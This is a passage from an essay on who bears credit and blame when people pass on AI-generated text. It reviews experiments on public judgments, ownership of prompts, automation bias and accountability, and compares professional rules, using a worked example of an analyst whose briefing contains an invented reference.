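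The asymmetry between credit and blame is less complete than it may look, because checking an output also takes effort and sometimes talent. An analyst who caught an invented reference in a fluent AI-written briefing would deserve credit for catching it, though not for the fluency. The asymmetry also doesn't depend on who the author is. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) lists one view on which generated works have no author and another on which the user and the system are coauthors. On either view, someone who passes a work on without checking it can still be negligent.

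### How the public assigns credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a character who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had either written the post using information from the internet, or generated it with a standard language model or a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

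The table shows how the average ratings changed. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. A programming error made the Singapore ratings without AI unusable.

| Country | Credit, standard model compared with no AI | Blame, standard model compared with no AI | Credit, personalised compared with standard | Blame, personalised compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +11.4* | +14.3* | +1.8 |
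| United States | −24.7* | +5.5 | +17.6* | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −3.1 | +5.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | no data | +17.6* | +3.7 |

Robin got less credit for work done with a standard model in all three countries with usable data, but didn't get significantly less blame in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. A non-significant result doesn't prove that blame stayed the same, but a large fall is unlikely. Even in China, the only country where average blame fell, the 95% interval excludes a fall of more than about 7 points.

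Robin got nearly as much credit with a personalised model as with no AI. Some participants explained that the model drew on Robin's own past work. The higher blame for personalised models in China was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues allowed for people's experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit in every condition, including when Robin used no AI. Earp and colleagues warn that the two ratings used different scales and may not be comparable. If they are comparable, AI widens an existing gap, mainly by lowering the credit. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," a reason that would also apply to the analyst.

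### Messages labelled as AI-assisted

Onlookers sometimes blame people less if they used AI. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Hohenstein and Jung reported in 2020 that people who knew AI had helped write a message held the sender less responsible when the conversation went badly. They called the AI a moral crumple zone. This reverses Elish's idea, because the machine absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

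The later research measured how far an AI label weakens what a message shows about its sender. In the first experiment, 119 participants judged how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send a particular message. The researchers combined the answers into a score, where 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way and higher scores point to a warm sender. An apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 when it was labelled as written with AI help. A message blaming the reader scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it.

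In the second experiment, 280 participants rated the sender's warmth from 1 to 7. The AI label lowered the average by 0.83 points for a thank-you message and 1.08 for an apology. It raised the average by 0.23 for a boast and 0.14 for a message of blame, but neither increase was statistically significant. The change for the blaming message in the first experiment wasn't significant on its own either (p = .21). So there is good evidence that AI labels weaken good impressions, but much less that they soften bad ones. The label also made senders seem less competent, which may discourage people from admitting that they used AI.

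These results don't necessarily conflict with the judgments about Robin. People read an apology partly to learn what the sender feels, so they care who wrote it. A false claim about flood insurance misleads readers no matter who wrote it, and in that respect the analyst's briefing is more like Robin's blog post than an apology.

### Paying to punish

Participants in these studies could assign blame at no cost to themselves, but Leib and colleagues made people pay to punish. First, one group chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth money, and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some of them had read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who made it, and that person lost three points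 for every point spent.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice that followed no advice. When the chooser had received selfish advice, they spent 4.35 points if it came from a person and 4.33 if it came from the AI. When the chooser had ignored advice to be generous, they spent 6.21 points if it came from a person and 6.03 if it came from the AI. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and its source made no detectable difference. The estimates are precise enough that any real difference between selfish advice from an AI and from a person is probably no more than about a third of a point. However, each participant judged every combination of choice and advice, so some may have deliberately treated the two sources alike.

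The same participants divided responsibility between the chooser and the adviser on a slider from 0 to 100. After selfish advice, they gave the chooser about two points more if the adviser was an AI. The difference is in the same direction as in Nyilasy and colleagues' results on AI and human teammates, but it is much smaller, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

The analyst can't claim even the modest reduction in responsibility that selfish advice brought. The AI system produced a false reference, but it didn't advise her to leave it unchecked.

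### What onlookers can tell us

These experiments show how users can expect to be treated, which is a matter of accountability. They can't settle what users deserve, because onlookers can be wrong, as they are when they blame an operator for a machine he couldn't control. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI and Chinese participants did not, but how blameworthy Robin is doesn't depend on which country the onlookers come from. Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from the common belief that carelessness is enough for blame. A survey could confirm that most people share this belief, but even complete agreement wouldn't show that it is true.

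Onlookers' expectations can still affect what a person ought to do. What the analyst vouches for when she sends a briefing depends partly on what her readers will think she is vouching for. If everyone in her office assumes that the sender has looked up the references, she gives an assurance she can't back up by sending the briefing without comment, but she promises less if the office treats generated briefings as rough drafts. De Fine Licht makes a similar point about teams that agree to exchange provisional drafts, but he adds that their agreement does not permit serious risks to outsiders. In the analyst's case, the outsiders are the households that need flood insurance, who had no part in any such agreement.

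### The analyst's missing reference

If the analyst had time for nine more searches, she met both conditions for responsibility. She could have looked up the remaining references or told the director that she hadn't, and she had good reason to suspect that one might be false. She deserves some blame for carelessness, though not for dishonesty, and probably not much, since she checked three references and the mistake came to light within a week. She would deserve more if an earlier briefing had contained an invented reference, or if her main recommendation had rested on this one. If her employer had given her ten minutes and insisted on her signature, she might deserve hardly any, and whoever set the limit would deserve more of the blame.

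Even if the analyst were fully excused from blame, she would still have something to do. De Fine Licht distinguishes blame for what has happened from forward-looking responsibility, which people have because they can make things go better next time. The analyst knows which references she looked up, so she is the obvious person to tell the director and check the remaining eight. She would have the same job if she had inherited the briefing from a predecessor and never opened it.

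## What makes users feel more responsible

To get twelve real references in the next briefing, the director could make the analyst feel that the briefing is hers, in the hope that she will then feel answerable for it and check it properly. The director could also help her understand the text, require her to justify it, or make the references quicker to look up. These remedies act on different steps of the extended argument, so one that increases her sense of ownership may not make her check more.

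### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel tested whether people feel more ownership of a generated text when they write longer prompts. In their first experiment, 31 people each wrote one story alone and had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo write three others from prompts of different lengths. Each story was 150 to 200 words long and based on three given nouns. A second experiment tested even longer prompts with 34 new people. The table shows average ownership ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

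| How the story came about | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | | 4.54 |
| Written alone | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Lengthening the prompt from 3 words to at least 150 closed about 62% of the gap in felt ownership between a barely prompted story and one the participant wrote alone. Longer prompts brought no further gain. People who wrote a prompt longer than the story itself still felt about 1.6 points less ownership than when they wrote alone.

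Someone who writes a 150-word prompt to get a story of about that length has more or less written a story already. Of the 62 longer prompts in the first experiment, 58 contained plot details. Participants may have felt more ownership simply because more of the story was theirs. They also saved little work. The longest prompts in that experiment took 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 for writing the story alone, and participants found them about as mentally demanding. The analyst would probably save little work too if she had to write a four-page prompt to get a four-page briefing.

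Few people would write that much voluntarily, so Joshi and Vogel changed the button that submits the prompt. Users had to hold it down for up to 20 or 60 seconds, but the wait shrank as they typed and disappeared at 150 words. Among 156 new participants, prompts averaged about 75 words with either delay and 35 with an ordinary button. Some people wrote much more, while others kept their prompts short and held the button.

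That experiment didn't measure ownership, but a follow-up reported in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* did. In it, 29 people used an ordinary button, the 60-second button, and a slider that they had to move up and down as many as 225 times unless they typed more. Median ownership, out of 100, was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the 60-second button and 47.5 with the slider. Nobody wrote a story unaided, so these figures don't show how much of the gap with unaided writing the techniques closed. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a second experiment, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt. With the 60-second button or the slider, median prompts grew to at least 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than without suggestions.

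In the first of these experiments, ownership correlated more closely with mental demand (0.50) and effort (0.42) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant said the slider had created a slightly deeper connection to the story because "I sort of had to work for it". But moving a slider adds nothing to a story and can't reveal a mistake in it. If the analyst became attached to her briefing this way, she would be just as attached to the version with the false reference.

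The ownership scores in all these experiments include an item on responsibility, so longer prompts may have made people feel more responsible as well as more attached. The experiments can't show whether longer prompts also made people more careful, because the short stories had no references to check.

### Suggestions in the user's own style

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a language model reduced a sample of each writer's work to five features, such as tone and formality. The software then used those features to prompt for suggestions. This raised writers' sense of ownership by 0.43 points, at most about half of what they lost by using AI. Presenting the AI as a coach did not prevent the loss.

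Writers with personalised suggestions also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Although they felt more ownership, they showed no sign of taking more care. They didn't edit significantly more, and raters judged their texts no better. They may have had less to correct because the suggestions fitted better, but this is hard to judge because the researchers didn't count factual errors.

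Matching the writer's style may even make errors harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues found that generic suggestions sometimes sounded more confident than the surrounding draft supported, so they felt as if somebody else had written them. This is unpleasant for a writer who wants the text to feel like her own, but it also prompts her to reread the sentence. The analyst might be less likely to question a false claim that sounded like her own writing.

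### Showing what the AI contributed

Some tools make users deal with the AI's contributions one at a time. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat window with a tool that attaches short comments to the passages they concern. In the study, 22 students revised other people's essays. They used each tool for one task on grammar and style and another on structure.

In the grammar and style task, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. One student said they pasted in the whole revised essay from the chat and read it over, while the comments made them think about which changes they wanted.

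Students also felt more ownership with the comments. They rated "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision" at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the chat. Average ratings for "I am responsible for at least part of the text" were 4.0 with the comments and 3.0 with the chat, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .069), possibly because the study was too small. The drawback was greater effort, which students rated at 73 out of 100 with the comments and 41 with the chat.

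*The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes a tool that records which passages of a text came from an AI and shows them to the writer. The paper reports that the tool strengthened writers' sense of ownership and encouraged them to evaluate the AI's help from the start, apparently because they felt more in control. Writers also don't have to compile a disclosure by hand. A display like this would help the analyst less if the AI had written nearly everything, since it would mark nearly the whole briefing without showing her which reference to check.

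Both tools seem to increase ownership and attention, whereas personalised style increased ownership without making users edit more. This suggests that users pay more attention because the tools make them decide about particular passages, and that ownership may be a by-product. These decisions may also improve understanding, as approving edits file by file may have done in Balepur and colleagues' programming study. But a student can consider every comment carefully and still accept a wrong one, and Lou and colleagues measured how much students changed, not whether the changes were right.

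### Having to justify one's work

Researchers have also tried the reverse of what Cummings feared, making people accountable to see whether they rely on software less blindly.

Much of this research comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

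Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used this kind of simulation to test accountability. Some students expected to have to justify their actions, while others did not. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. In her report to NASA, Skitka notes that people make such errors even after training that tells them they are primarily responsible for all decisions. Expecting to explain their actions may therefore reduce people's errors more than being told they are responsible.

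Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who *felt* accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. The two sources probably describe the same pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

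This is some of the closest evidence for the third premise of the extended argument, because it links felt responsibility to checking. But it is only a correlation, and Mosier and colleagues looked for it after the main comparison had shown no effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and a pilot who has just verified everything can more easily say that he felt accountable. The researchers' demands may have made no difference because professional pilots already felt accountable.

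Accountability may matter most when the software is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, helped by an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each of the four groups had only 13 people, so the apparent benefit of accountability could be partly luck.

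Accountability may also change conduct without changing how people feel. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but did not detectably differ in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. An employer might therefore be able to get more careful work without weakening the moral buffer. However, people who think nobody is collecting data have little reason to try, and feeling prepared to justify a decision isn't the same as feeling responsible for it.

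Wilkins also cites a review of research that didn't involve automation, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. The analyst knows her director well, so if the director always asks about costs and never about sources, she may prepare good answers about costs and not check the sources.

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned some users of a language model to be held accountable and then counted the errors they left uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It describes a large experiment on effort rather than accountability, in which 2,784 participants labelled material with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when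 doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

### Making checks easier

If extra work discourages people from correcting errors, the director could reduce the work instead of trying to change how the analyst feels. Three studies by Skitka offer some support for this. Students imagined flying a plane, driving a car or supervising a nuclear reactor while a computer and the traditional gauges disagreed about whether something was wrong or what to do about it. The students were shown what each source indicated and how reliable it was, and they had no general preference for the computer. In the flight simulation, where participants had to check the gauges themselves, they often followed the computer aid instead. Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look for other evidence, not because they see it and discount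 it.

The imagined cases were easier than real ones, since nobody in an office learns that a source is right exactly 90% of the time. But they suggest a simple change to briefings: show the first page of each cited article next to the reference. Suppose it takes two minutes to look up a reference and ten seconds to glance at a page that is already on the screen. The analyst's nine remaining checks would then take a minute and a half instead of 18 minutes. At nearly six o'clock, saving that time would probably improve the briefing more than any feeling of ownership would, even if she blamed the AI system for everything. She would have to trust the software to find the right page, though.

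Making checks easier also keeps the benefits of automation. Skitka's monitoring aid caused errors, but students who had it still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A remedy that made people too anxious about their responsibility to use the aid would have made them worse at the task.

### Rules that name a responsible person

Professions usually make a named person answer for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets a widely used standard for who may be an author. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what lawyers vouch for when they sign or file court papers. The developers of the Linux operating system have guidance for contributors who use AI coding assistants. The table compares what these three require.

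| Rule | Who answers | What that person must do | What it requires about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal standard | Every named author | Contribute substantially, help write or revise the work, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it | Authors review its output carefully and disclose its use; it can't be an author |
| Rule 11 | Whoever signs or files the paper | Make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" into the law and the facts | Nothing specific |
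| Linux guidance | The person who submits the code | Review all generated code, follow the licensing rules and take full responsibility | The contributor names the tool; it can't sign off on code |

None of these rules requires anyone to feel that the work is theirs. They also require different kinds of validation. The journal standard and the Linux guidance require careful review, which someone could take to mean only a close rereading. Rule 11 doesn't specify how to check anything, but a lawyer who cites twelve cases and looks up three would struggle to call that a reasonable inquiry. A Linux contributor's sign-off mainly certifies the right to submit the code, and the duty to review it comes from the separate guidance on AI.

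Disclosure lets readers know they may need to be careful, but Johanna Larsson noticed that it can also give the user an excuse. The journal standard and the Linux guidance guard against this by making a person responsible as well as requiring disclosure.

It is much less clear whether the rules change behaviour. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Other lawyers have since made the same mistake, so the threat of a fine doesn't stop everyone. Rule 11 may still make some lawyers more careful, but nobody counts those who looked up a case only because they had to sign. Measuring the effect of such rules would require comparing error rates between otherwise similar courts, journals or software projects with different rules, and a limited search found no such comparison.

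The accountability experiments are only indirect evidence for such rules, because their participants expected to justify themselves soon afterwards. A lawyer may sign hundreds of papers without anyone asking how she checked them, and signing can become as routine as accepting terms and conditions. It may help to ask people to confirm something specific, such as "I have opened every reference", rather than to accept responsibility in general. Köbis and colleagues' participants cheated most when they could set a vague goal, and a vague promise may leave similar room for excuses.

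### When users lack the time or means to check

An employer can easily name a responsible person, but this may be unfair to that person. An employee who has ten minutes to approve each briefing can't look up twelve references if each takes two minutes. If a rule makes him sign anyway, it puts him in a moral crumple zone, where he takes the blame for errors he had no time to catch. Like Faas and colleagues' participants with a single action, he may not even feel responsible.

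Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that negligence means ignoring readily accessible evidence. By that definition, he might not be negligent either, because evidence that takes 24 minutes to consult is not readily accessible to someone who has ten.

A defender of the rules can reply that duties must come with the means to carry them out. The employee needs enough time, access to the articles and permission to reject a briefing, so others have duties too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats automation bias as a problem of users, technical design and organisations, and makes recommendations based on case studies of each. Rule 11 already spreads responsibility to some extent, because a law firm normally shares it when one of its lawyers breaks the rule. This gives the firm a reason to allow time for checking.

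More time makes the duty to check references fairer, but people may not use it to check. Oertel and colleagues' participants apparently did not. The employer could allow 24 minutes for references and tell the employee in advance that someone will pick one briefing in ten and ask which articles he opened. If the employer cannot spare 24 minutes, the briefing can include a note listing the unchecked references.
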